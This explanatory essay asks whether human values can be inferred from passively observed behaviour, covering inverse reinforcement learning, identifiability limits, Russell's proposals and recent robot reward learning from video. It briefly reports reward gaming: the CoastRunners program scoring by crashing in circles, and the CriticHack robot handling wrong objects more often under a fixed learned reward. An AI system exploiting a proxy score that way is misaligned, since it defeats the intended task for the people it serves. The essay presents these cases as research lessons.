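# Can human values be learned by passively observing human behaviour at scale?

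## What is being inferred when a machine learns values by watching people?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what people want from evidence about them, instead of relying on a programmer to write it down, which tends to go badly. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training a machine to pursue a goal, the designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or action a number representing how much somebody wants it. The rule for chess is easy to write, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention scrambling an egg as a task with no obvious rule. A plausible rule can also lead to behaviour the designer didn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe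 a program training on the racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

Human behaviour may offer a way round the problem. People constantly act on what they want, and many of their actions leave *behavioural data*, meaning any record of what people did, such as video, clicks, purchases, driving logs or written text. Whether these records are enough on their own depends on what a machine has to infer from them and on what counts as enough.

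### Watching, as opposed to asking

*Passive observation* is learning from behaviour that the learner did not request, influence or ask about. Much of the evidence used in value-learning research fails one of those conditions.

Someone demonstrating a task on purpose can act differently from someone with the same values who is just doing it, because the demonstrator chooses actions that display those values. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner alone works efficiently and keeps the raw meat away from other food. A cook teaching a complete novice also makes sure the novice sees the hand-washing, because that is how the novice learns that raw chicken must not touch anything else.

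Asking people questions goes beyond passive observation. In preference-based learning, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses alongside learning from observed behaviour, an expert compares two courses of action and says which is better. An experimenter can also change the environment and see how people respond, which Rawat and Rust describe as a luxury. Active learning falls between passive observation and these methods, because the machine still watches but chooses the situation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both learning from a fixed set of recordings and active learning, in which the learner selects the starting point of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an older method that requests demonstrations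 in the situations where the learner is least sure.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, draw the line elsewhere, between information that people purposefully communicate and information that they leak. Their example of a leak is a row of shoes by the front door. A robot can gather that someone wanted the shoes tidy, although nobody lined them up to inform it. Learning from the shoes is passive observation. A person who shoves the robot aside also leaks a preference, but learning from the shove is not passive observation because the robot provoked it. In an online cooking lesson, the cook is teaching, but not at the machine's request, so learning from the recording still counts as passive observation.

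### One person, cake or fruit

Suppose someone eats in the same canteen every working day and finishes with either cake or fruit. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects the choice, such as what is on the counter, the hour, and how hungry they are. The *action* is taking the cake or the fruit. Their *policy* describes what they do in every state, including states in which nobody has yet seen them. Under one possible policy, they take cake on 70% of ordinary days and fruit every day in the week after a visit to the dentist.

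Researchers usually represent a person's values formally as a reward function, R, which scores what happens at each step. They also refer to the *value* of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards, normally discounted for delay. For example, cake may taste better than another snack but have a lower value if it makes the person feel unwell all afternoon.

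Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns R into a policy the *planner*. It contains all the person's skill, error and bias. In their notation p(R) = π, where p is the planner and π the policy, and any pair (p, R) that produces the policy is a *decomposition* of it. A camera over the canteen counter records actions, which are samples of π, but it doesn't record p or R. In an essay on the pitfalls of this kind of inference, Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody ever observes human values or beliefs directly. On film, a person who takes cake because they didn't notice the fruit looks the same as a person who wanted cake.

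### Running the choice backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Later work mostly assumes only that behaviour is approximately optimal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues call this assumption a big limitation when people are still learning how to get what they want.

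IRL is easiest to state as Bayesian inference:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(actions | R)

P(R) is the *prior*, the plausibility of each candidate reward function before any observation. P(actions | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken the recorded actions. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*, the plausibility of each candidate after observation.

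The delicate part is the likelihood. To compute it, the machine needs an account of how a person with a given R behaves, which is to say it needs a planner before it can begin. The standard choice is a *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann-rational) planner, which picks better options more often and makes random errors that grow rarer as the stakes rise. It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(b × value). With two options this reduces to

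P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bD))

where D is how much more the person values cake than fruit, and b is how reliably they choose the better option. At b = 0 they may as well toss a coin. As b grows, they almost never pick the worse one. With b fixed at 1, a gap of D = 3 produces cake 95% of the time.

The same rule can be used in reverse, to infer values from choices. If the camera records the person choosing cake on 70% of days, the logarithm of the odds gives bD = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. These lunches imply that the person values cake over fruit by about 0.85 if b = 1, but by only about 0.42 if b = 2.

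The record determines only the product of b and the reward gap, not either one separately. This is harmless for lunch alone, because reward has no natural unit and doubling every number changes no choice, but it matters when the machine compares one decision with another. Suppose the same person would take one job offer over a second with 70% probability. Setting b = 1 for both decisions implies that the two jobs are exactly as far apart in reward as the cake and the fruit. Jobs are probably harder to judge, which would make b lower and the gap larger, but this cannot be confirmed from the two percentages alone.

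More data helps when the record of choices can determine the answer. This example keeps b at 1 and starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the person prefers cake by 0.85, is indifferent, or prefers fruit by 0.85. If the person chooses cake at seven of ten lunches, the probabilities become about 68%, 30% and 2%. If they choose it at seventy of a hundred, the preference for cake is more than 3,700 times as likely as indifference. Statisticians call bD *identifiable* because enough data determines it. A quantity is *unidentifiable* if several values fit equally well however much data there is.

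Lunches from this one situation cannot show that the choice rule is wrong, because any frequency strictly between zero and one corresponds to some value of bD. If the canteen keeps the cake at eye level and the fruit behind a pillar, part of the 70% is a *systematic bias*, an error that goes in the same direction each time and so does not average out. A hundred more lunches would only narrow the machine's estimate around the wrong number. *Misspecification* means inferring with a model of the person that is wrong in some respect.

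The formula also doesn't explain the other 30% of lunches. Rawat and Rust point out that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same mathematics with different explanations for why choices look random. In the economists' explanation, the person always takes what is best for them that day, and the choices look random only because an outsider cannot see their passing moods and circumstances. Early Bayesian IRL treated the randomness as failure to optimise. A machine designed to serve this person well would bring fruit on some days under the first explanation and cake every day under the second. Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption that observation cannot supply about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*.

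### Why not simply copy people?

A machine could instead learn the policy directly, without inferring what people want. *Imitation learning* does this by treating each recorded situation as an input and the person's action as the correct output.

Copying behaviour works poorly when circumstances change. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes when explaining how a self-driving car might learn from human drivers. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled after training. A version that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one with access to a learned reward function developed a new, crawling gait. Steinhardt and Evans add that people and software face different tasks.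 A program would never need to do most of what people do in videos and books, so copying it is of little direct use.

The other reason for wanting R is to do better than the person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, writes that a perfectly accurate model of someone leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A copy of the canteen customer takes fruit 30% of the time, repeating any mistakes, while a machine that maximises the inferred reward takes cake every time. That is better if the customer chose fruit by mistake, but worse if their appetite changed from day to day. Any advantage IRL has over copying therefore comes from its model of the person's mistakes. Christiano draws the same conclusion and calls the error model "the main affair".

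### Three standards for "suffices"

Someone who asks whether observation is enough could want to use what is learned for any of three tasks, which vary greatly in difficulty.

Under the *prediction standard*, observation suffices if the machine can predict what people will do. Rawat and Rust recount that in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this family to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips they had held back. Every decomposition that yields the right policy passes this test equally well, even if it attributes odd wants to the drivers, and so does a model that imitates the drivers without using a reward function.

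Under the *task standard*, a machine must infer the goal of a familiar task accurately enough to carry out the task under ordinary conditions. Google Maps is the largest published example that Rawat and Rust know of. Its engineers used IRL on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%. Christiano expects this to work in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Such domains include driving from one place to another, but probably not designing a city or running a company.

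The task standard is easier to meet because the machine often needs to identify only the best option, not how much better it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a predictor that can only watch a person who is still learning what they like, but whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. They proved that, in the simplest version, the predictor does nearly as well as the person by assuming that whatever the person picked last time is best, but that no method can guarantee recovery of the full reward function from such a person. If the person instead settles into the noisily rational rule, a predictor that uses b and fixes a scale can recover the reward function by averaging their choices. The person's errors make this possible, because a customer who takes cake every day reveals that they prefer cake to fruit, but not by how much.

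Under the third and hardest standard, observation suffices if it yields a target that stays good when a system far more capable than people pursues it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah examines this aim in *What is ambitious value learning?*. *Ambitious value learning* means learning an explicit utility function (here the same as a reward function) from human behaviour. The function should capture what people care about, so that a machine optimising it makes the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah describes the idea to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong aim.

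Shah's version assumes unlimited computing power and lets the researcher put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. Christiano's related "easy goal inference problem" gives the machine a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. Both provide far more information about behaviour than passive observation does, so an obstacle that remains in those settings also applies to learning from any collection of videos and logs.

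The natural measure of failure is *regret*, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best available, judged by the true reward function. If the canteen customer values fruit 0.85 more than cake and a machine serves cake, the regret is 0.85 per lunch, and the customer can send the plate back. A system that remakes a city around a mistaken target causes far more regret, in situations that no record covers and where people may be unable to reverse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of the policy leaves every reward function possible, so a machine could predict behaviour perfectly and still be unable to determine which reward function to pursue.

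Some readers of Shah's essay doubted that there is a target to find. One objected that a person given different experiences would become a different person with different values. Shah had no plan to tackle that problem, but replied that one could in principle rank all possible courses of action, take the best, and call any utility function that favours it the target. Missing the target slightly might then do only slight harm. But Shah also warns in the essay that small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. In CoastRunners, for example, the score was a serviceable guide for anyone who drove the boat round the course, but not for the strategy the program found.

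## Why might a large enough record of behaviour be thought sufficient?

The best-known case for learning values from behaviour comes from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who set out inverse reinforcement learning with Ng. It began in 1997, when Russell and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one but didn't know what reward to use. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, recalls walking to the supermarket, noticing that the slope and uneven paving changed his gait, and realising that they could instead start from the behaviour, which they already had, and ask what the animal was optimising. The answer would also let them predict how a cockroach would run somewhere new, such as on a bumpy treadmill that sloped sideways.

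Russell later applied the same idea to people. According to a profile in Quanta Magazine, he decided in 2014 that AI should improve the overall quality of human experience, and wondered how a machine could know what that was. A few months later, while he was talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it occurred to him that a machine that was unsure what people wanted could use inverse reinforcement learning to find out.

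### Russell's principle and its scope

Russell's proposal rests on three principles: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior". Researchers still build on them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, starts its formal model from all three.

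Preferences here cover everything a person might care about. Russell imagines somebody watching two films, each showing in full a future life they might lead, and saying which life they would rather have. He gives two reasons for tying preferences to behaviour. First, a preference that had no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. Second, a machine with no information about what people want would be no use to them, and their choices provide some.

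"Behaviour" in this principle is broader than what a passive observer sees. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that a robot would get its information "primarily by observation of human choices". But one of the choices he described was a person reacting to the robot by switching it off, from which the robot learns that what it was doing was wrong. Answers, permissions and corrections are also behaviour in this sense, and in the book Russell expects machines to ask questions and do trial runs of their plans.

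A machine that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to ask. In one of Russell's examples, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and not booking is worth 0. Explaining the plan and letting Harriet veto it is worth 18, because she would stop the 40% of cases where the value is negative, and the other 60% are worth 30 on average. If the robot were certain what Harriet wanted, it would gain nothing by asking.

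Russell also does not assume that people choose well. The Go champion Lee Sedol made at least one move that guaranteed he would lose to the program AlphaGo, but it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. To interpret the move, a machine needs a model of the limits of human thinking, and Russell told the TED audience that this model would be very complicated.

Records play a large part in Russell's proposal. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he suggests that books and novels could supply a general prior about human preferences, the P(R) of Bayesian inference, which interaction with an individual would then refine. For example, the machine learns that this person is a vegan, then that they voted for Donald Trump, and tries to reconcile the two. Russell therefore treats records as a good start. People who hope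 that records are enough on their own have to argue that the interaction is unnecessary, and there are four arguments for that.

### The data already exist

Supervised learning trains a machine on examples with the right answers attached, and people have to produce those examples for each task. Steinhardt and Evans, who are critics of learning values from observation alone, point out that any record of human behaviour is potential data for inverse reinforcement learning, and that Facebook's logs alone provide trillions of data points.

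Russell counts much more than logs as evidence. He includes books, films and broadcasts, and even Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper ingots traded for barley, which give some idea of how much people wanted each. Like the shoes by the front door, the arrangement of a house is evidence. An alien who arrived while all the humans were away on holiday could learn from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases in the middle of the tables that people don't want them to fall and break.

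Many records contain judgements as well as actions. Russell said in the talk that most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". A novel about a theft usually shows who suffered and who objected, while security footage of the theft would not. Russell's slides for another talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, list both behaviour and people's attitudes towards it as evidence.

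Much of this material is unreliable. Russell mentions propaganda, the ravings of lunatics and the pronouncements of politicians, and he told the TED audience that books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. He answers that a machine need not take any of it at face value, because it can consider that the person behind each statement may have a reason to mislead. That is sensible, but it makes what the machine learns depend even more on its model of people.

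In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a model of what a user wants on that user's feedback, and then training an agent to satisfy the model. They noted that a great deal of existing video and prose contained useful information about human intentions, but most of it lacked annotations that such a model could learn from directly. One option was to pay for annotations. The films longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database ran to about 500,000 hours, so at ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour, annotating them would cost about $50 million. The other option was unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unannotated data. Leike and colleagues suggested both as ways to reduce the feedback a user must give, but their agenda still relied on that feedback.

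This hope is still current. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, accepts that real-world data is often noisy, partial or biased, but ranks it among the most informative sources for aligning language models. However, its evidence includes preferences people state when asked, as well as things they simply did.

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a more direct way to use the vast stock of unlabelled videos and documents. Traditional methods repeatedly guess a reward function, train an agent on it, compare the agent with the human and adjust the guess. Malomgré and Simoens would skip the agent and score each situation by how well it fits a body of expert data. For robots, that could mean learning what natural movement looks like from large amounts of video. The method is called "interactionless"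 because it leaves out the agent, but people remain heavily involved. They first set the constraints used to filter the data, then judge the flaws that automated tests find and approve each repair. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an expert, since this can't be determined from the videos.

### People read each other all the time

A large record of behaviour is useful only if what people want can be inferred from what they do, and people make such inferences constantly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell gives the example of watching someone press buttons at a cash machine and take the money. The watcher perceives a person getting money out, rather than arms and hands moving along certain paths. If the person then steps back and repeats the process, the watcher may wonder whether they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If the watcher then notices a film camera, they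 conclude that the person is acting.

In the DeepMind agenda, Leike and colleagues assume that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans can learn one another's. They add that machines given enough labelled examples already learn concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a photograph. The comparison is imperfect because footage of a person at a cash machine, unlike a labelled photograph, does not come with the right answer. Leike and colleagues also suggest that a machine that became good at a broad range of real-world tasks might learn concepts like fairness and cooperation along the way, and might then need much less teaching about what people want.

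Russell is more guarded. He thinks the task is probably possible, because humans learn their values from others with only a little guidance from biology. But humans have the advantage of being able to use their own minds to simulate other people's. A child can reason that Mum must want something because she is doing what the child would do to get it. Russell did not expect machines to have a complete model of human thinking soon, and recommended studying the main ways people depart from rationality. People can often infer what others think and want, which is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof because people start with assumptions about each other that the proof leaves out.

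### Varied situations rule out explanations

In the cash machine example, only a wider view showed that the person was acting. A large record of behaviour might reveal people's values in the same way, by showing them in so many situations that wrong explanations would not fit some of them.

In the canteen that keeps the cake at eye level, for example, customers may choose it 70% of the time because they prefer it or because they see it first. If a second canteen keeps the fruit at eye level, customers who prefer cake should still choose it 70% of the time, but those who take what they see first should choose it only 30% of the time. If customers at the second canteen chose cake at seven of ten lunches, the odds that they prefer it would rise by a factor of about 30. Those ten lunches would be better evidence than another million from the first canteen, where both explanations predict 70%.

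Leike and colleagues cite work by Amin and colleagues (2017) showing that a machine can identify the reward function of a fully rational person if it can design a sequence of tasks for them. A passive observer can't design tasks, but with billions of people on record, people may already have faced most of the tasks that a designer would choose. For example, some canteens put the fruit in front and some charge double for cake, as a designer might do to test what people value in food.

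Variety also helps explain why a machine that learns from bad behaviour need not copy it. Russell imagines an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary is too low to send his children to university. Russell expects the machine to learn that the official badly wants his children to be educated, and to look for ways to help him that don't harm anyone else. But greed would explain the bribe equally well, so to reach Russell's interpretation the machine would also need to see what the official did with the money.

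### A million lunches

The remaining argument is that mistakes average out in a large enough record. A distracted customer sometimes takes cake when they meant to take fruit, or the reverse, but across millions of choices these errors should roughly cancel, leaving a record of what people actually prefer.

For purely random errors, this works very well. Imagine 5,000 customers who have the same tastes and eat 200 lunches each, which makes a million choices, 70% of them for cake. With b fixed at 1, as before, the estimate of D, their preference for cake over fruit, is about 0.85. Its 95% margin of error is

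1.96 / √(n × 0.7 × 0.3)

where n is the number of choices. A hundred lunches would give 0.85 ± 0.43. A million give 0.85 ± 0.004.

Now suppose that the sight of the cake tempts people. It adds an amount t to the cake's pull at the counter without making the cake worth any more to them. The choice rule becomes

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + t)))

The million lunches now determine only the sum, D + t, which is 0.85. If t = 0, then D = 0.85 and the customers prefer cake. If t = 1.5, then D = −0.65 and they prefer fruit, and would choose cake only about 34% of the time without the temptation. Both answers fit the data equally well. A billion lunches would reduce the margin of error to about 0.0001 without making either answer more likely. The temptation is a systematic bias that every customer shares, so it doesn't cancel out as their slips do.

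Biases that vary from person to person only partly cancel out. Suppose D is 0.85 for everyone, but half the customers are tempted (t = 1.5) and the other half hold back out of guilt (t = −1.5). The tempted half choose cake 91% of the time and the guilty half 34%. Together they choose it 63% of the time, which implies a D of only 0.52. The machine would correctly infer that customers prefer cake but underestimate how strongly. It could do better with a separate record for each customer, because its estimates would be 2.35 for tempted customers and −0.65 for guilty ones, which average to 0.85.

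Pooling can also hide differences in what people want. A 70% share for cake could mean that everyone chooses cake seven days in ten, or that 70% of customers always choose cake and 30% always choose fruit. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with opinion polls that sample different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have done so while 4% switched away. Steinhardt and Evans expected most of the available behavioural data to have the same weakness, because it consists of short snapshots of many people instead of long records of the same people.

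### What would have to be true

Records alone are enough only if they cover the preferences that matter. Russell ties preferences to choices that people make or would make, but a record contains only choices they have made. Each important preference, including those about kinds of life that nobody has yet led, must therefore have affected some recorded choice or be inferable from preferences that did.

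Leike and colleagues wrote that infinite data "from the right distribution" would be enough to learn the correct reward function, given a large enough model. They were discussing data in which people had judged the outcomes. With unlabelled video and text, the machine must also work out what people did, what they knew at the time and what else they could have done.

People's errors must also either be random or vary enough across people and situations to be noticeable. Russell's theorems assume a rational person. He reports that their lessons still hold when behaviour is somewhat random, but that it is far from clear whether they hold given the complexities of real humans.

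Even when an influence on behaviour is noticeable, calling it an error requires a normative assumption. Suppose a canteen moves the cake and the fruit to the same shelf, and cake's share falls from 70% to 34%. The record now shows that the old position raised the log-odds of choosing cake by about 1.5. Fruit is the real preference only if the old position was a temptation. Some customers may have been carrying a full tray and preferred whatever was easier to reach.

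## What have machines learned so far from unlabelled video and text?

Robots provide the most direct tests so far of whether a machine can learn a reward from records that nobody made for it. People have already filmed themselves doing many of the jobs an owner might give a robot, and writing a reward by hand for each job is slow. Language models are the other large test, because their training starts with text that people mostly wrote for other purposes.

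### How a clip becomes a reward

In an unlabelled clip of somebody closing a drawer, the early frames show the drawer open and the late ones show it nearly shut, if the person succeeded. A frame's position in the clip can therefore serve as a label for how close the person was to finishing.

In 2025, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, built a reward on this idea. They pick three frames from a clip: a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j somewhere in between. The label for frame j is

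progress = |j − i| / |g − i|

If i is frame 20 and g is frame 120, frame 70 gets a label of 0.5. A neural network receives the three images without their frame numbers and learns to predict the label. It outputs a best estimate, μ, and a measure of its uncertainty, because camera movement and repeated actions make some frames hard to place.

To turn this into a reward for a robot, the researchers give the network the robot's first camera image, its latest one and a picture of the finished job. The reward is

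reward = μ − 0.4H

where H is the entropy of the prediction, which grows with the uncertainty. The robot tries things out, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that raised the score more likely.

Several newer methods also get their labels from when each frame appears in a video. *Large Reward Models* (2026) divides each clip into tenths and treats later frames as further along in the task. Its clips come from 24 sources, but only two show human hands and most of the rest show robots. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a model to put shuffled frames back in order. A robot then earns a reward when the model's ordering of its camera images matches the order in which they were taken.

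All of this assumes that the people in the clips were succeeding at what they wanted to do. Ayalew and colleagues say that their method relies on steady progress towards the goal. They therefore assume a planner that never wastes a moment, which is stricter than the noisily rational planner described earlier, which can make mistakes. Someone who opens two wrong drawers while looking for a corkscrew is credited with progress for both. If a clip that ends with a glass smashed on the floor stays in the collection, the smashed glass gets a label of 1.

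The reward also depends on a goal that somebody else supplies. Suppose a camera films the canteen customer on a cake day and on a fruit day. The first clip shows steady progress towards cake, and the second towards fruit. A robot could learn from them how to fetch either, but it would still need a picture of cake or fruit to know which to bring. These methods can therefore meet the task standard at best, because they take the choice of task as given.

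### What robots have done with these rewards

Earlier work needed more help from people. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network to judge whether two videos showed the same task. They used human videos with activity labels, which identified the matching pairs, and a small number of robot demonstrations. To give the robot a new task, a person showed it one video of a human doing it. The robot predicted a video of the result for each of many possible action sequences, then carried out the sequence whose video best matched the human one.

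Adding the varied human videos raised success by 15 to 20 percentage points over training on robot data alone, and the method worked on a real robot arm in a setting it had not seen. This was good evidence that ordinary footage of people could help a robot with a quite different body. But the reward measured resemblance to a demonstration that somebody had chosen to give, and the footage was labelled, so the method did not learn from video alone.

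PROGRESSOR did not use activity labels. For tests on a real robot arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained the reward on more than 1.2 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen videos. They then collected 40 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a cup in its place. They deliberately made half the demonstrations fail. In the failed drawer demonstrations, for example, the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres.

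The robot learned by imitating the demonstrations, but its training gave more weight to the moments that the reward scored highly. Over 20 attempts at each task, it did better on average than robots using three other video-based rewards, and plain imitation did poorly on the harder tasks. The reward, learned from video of people in kitchens, helped separate good robot demonstrations from bad ones. This is a success by the task standard, but a limited one, because the robot still learned its movements from demonstrations made for it.

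The robot in this experiment did not learn by trial and error, which Ayalew and colleagues tested only in simulation, using rewards trained on 100 expert recordings of each task. A robot that has just started learning moves erratically and produces images unlike any in the expert recordings, and a network trained only on those recordings can wrongly give these images high scores. To correct this, the researchers repeatedly trained the network to score the robot's own attempts at 90% of their previous scores. On the simulated drawer-opening and hammering tasks, the robot then overtook the other methods within a tenth of the training time. On a simple reaching task, its performance later declined, possibly because the network kept lowering the scores of attempts that had become as good as the expert's.

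### From 40% to 81%

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and other institutions, used human video to learn more than the reward. In *Learning from Failure*, they trained three models on about a million video samples. The first proposes hand movements, the second predicts how a movement will change the scene, and the third estimates how close the scene is to success.

The last of these is the reward-like part. Its training target at time t is

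V = γ^(T − t) × r

where T is the end of the recording, r is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a moment 100 steps before a success is worth about 0.37, and a moment 10 steps before is worth about 0.90. The clock still sets the size of the label, as in PROGRESSOR, but the outcome now sets its sign. A recording that ends in failure counts for less and less as it goes on.

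Videos of humans show few of the failures that robots have, so the team let a robot practise on its own for about three hours. A person then steered the robot by remote control to give it 25 demonstrations of each task. Finally, the robot made two rounds of 20 attempts per task. When an attempt failed, the system found a similar moment in a successful attempt and used it to generate possible corrections. It predicted the result of each and trained on the correction with the highest value. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, but didn't show the robot what it should have done.

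The average success rate over seven tasks on two robots rose from 40.0% to 81.0%. The tasks included putting socks in a drawer, taking a drink from a microwave and sweeping. The team also took 30 moments at which the robot had failed and, at each one, tried the corrections that the learned value rated best, middle and worst. The best-rated corrections rescued 19 attempts, the middle-rated 10 and the worst-rated 1.

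The robot that scored 40% had already trained on the human video, so the rise to 81% doesn't measure the video's contribution. A separate test measured that contribution on the five tasks that the team gave to one of the robots. The full system succeeded in 85.3% of attempts (64 of 75), compared with 52.0% (39 of 75) for the same procedure without any human video. Replacing the human video with an equally large collection of remote-controlled robot recordings gave 61.3%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the human videos may have helped because they showed more kinds of objects and homes, although the two collections also differed in camera angle and in the actions they contained.

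This is the strongest of the video results by the task standard, but it goes beyond passive observation because a person also reported whether the job got done. The value model needed that feedback, and even with it did not always detect when a failure had become permanent. In eight attempts where the robot had changed the scene so much that it could no longer complete the task, 18% of the frames after the error still produced "corrections" that the system trained on.

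### Scores that rise when the job goes wrong

Researchers often test a reward by checking whether its score rises through a video of a successful task. Any reward based on frame order passes this test too easily, since a score that only tracked elapsed time would also pass. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that ordering frames, detecting success and training a better robot are tests of different properties.

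Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built a test around cases where elapsed time is a poor guide to success. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks and marked which parts of each task had been achieved or undone at each moment. In one kind of case, the robot makes the right movements without the right effect, such as wiping a table without removing the stain. In another, it handles an object skilfully but puts it in the wrong place. They then tested 27 systems for scoring robots, including several of 2026's leading general-purpose models. Many of these systems had learned from labelled robot data, so their weaknesses aren't unique to rewards learned from elapsed time.

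When asked to pick the most complete attempt at a task, the best systems were right at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. But none of them reliably noticed when a robot lost progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best combined score for detecting these setbacks when it saw the frames in sequence. About 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it reported only 24% of those that happened.

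Liang and colleagues plotted nine systems' progress scores for a video in which a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over. Five systems lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two ended with higher scores than before the fall. Detecting that an object had been put in the wrong place was harder, because a careful movement to the wrong destination looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Many systems also kept reporting progress when the task wasn't visible to the camera.

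*Yuheng* (2026) links part of this to the labels, because training on the share of time elapsed in expert demonstrations makes scores too optimistic when a task stalls or goes backwards. Liang and colleagues describe one partial remedy, which repeats or reverses parts of clips during training so that the model also sees progress stop and fall. This gives the model some setbacks to learn from, but a reversed clip of a drawer closing is not much like a real failure, such as a robot knocking over a shelf.

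These errors do little harm if a person only uses the scores to choose among recordings, but they matter more when a robot trains to raise the score. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward could increase both its successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object. This is a small-scale example of the danger that the third standard for "suffices" addresses, because a reward has to be more accurate the harder a machine is trained to maximize it.

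### Movements learned from a million hours

The largest video projects mostly don't learn a reward at all. They learn to predict how people's hands will move.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) used 20,854 hours of *egocentric* video, filmed by a camera on the person's head. Software estimated the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand. The team then used imitation learning to train a model to predict the next movements from the current image and a written instruction.

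Each doubling of the hours of video reduced the prediction error on unseen recordings by about 0.002 on the scale Zheng and colleagues used. Robots also did better with more video. After further training on demonstrations of five fiddly tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, they scored an average of 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The score gives partial credit under a scheme the researchers wrote, in which picking up the syringe, for example, earns 0.1.

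Larger collections have followed. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, which the company compares to about 170 years of waking life. According to *ZEGO* (2026), increasing the human video from a thousand hours to a million raised DYNA-2's average performance on 14 robot tasks from 20% to 53% when the later robot training was kept the same. For *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled another million hours of video from both first-person and third-person cameras.

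Other teams have isolated the effect of human video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared models trained with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of it, keeping the robot data and the amount of training the same. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that variety helps as well as quantity, and describes a project called HumanScale, in which human video could be more useful than the same number of hours of robot data.

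There is therefore strong evidence that scale works by the prediction standard, and by the task standard once a robot has had some training of its own, but this evidence is only about skill. A robot can learn a lot about how to roll up a T-shirt from 20,000 hours of video of hands, but it learns whether its owner wants the T-shirt rolled up from the owner's instruction. Like any imitator, it would also copy a clumsy habit if enough people shared it.

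"Unlabelled" also needs some qualification. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that human video was more useful when clips contained complete episodes and came with detailed captions. Cutting a long recording into complete episodes requires a person or a program to decide where one task stops and the next begins, and that decision involves a view about what the person in the video was trying to do.

### Paying people to be filmed

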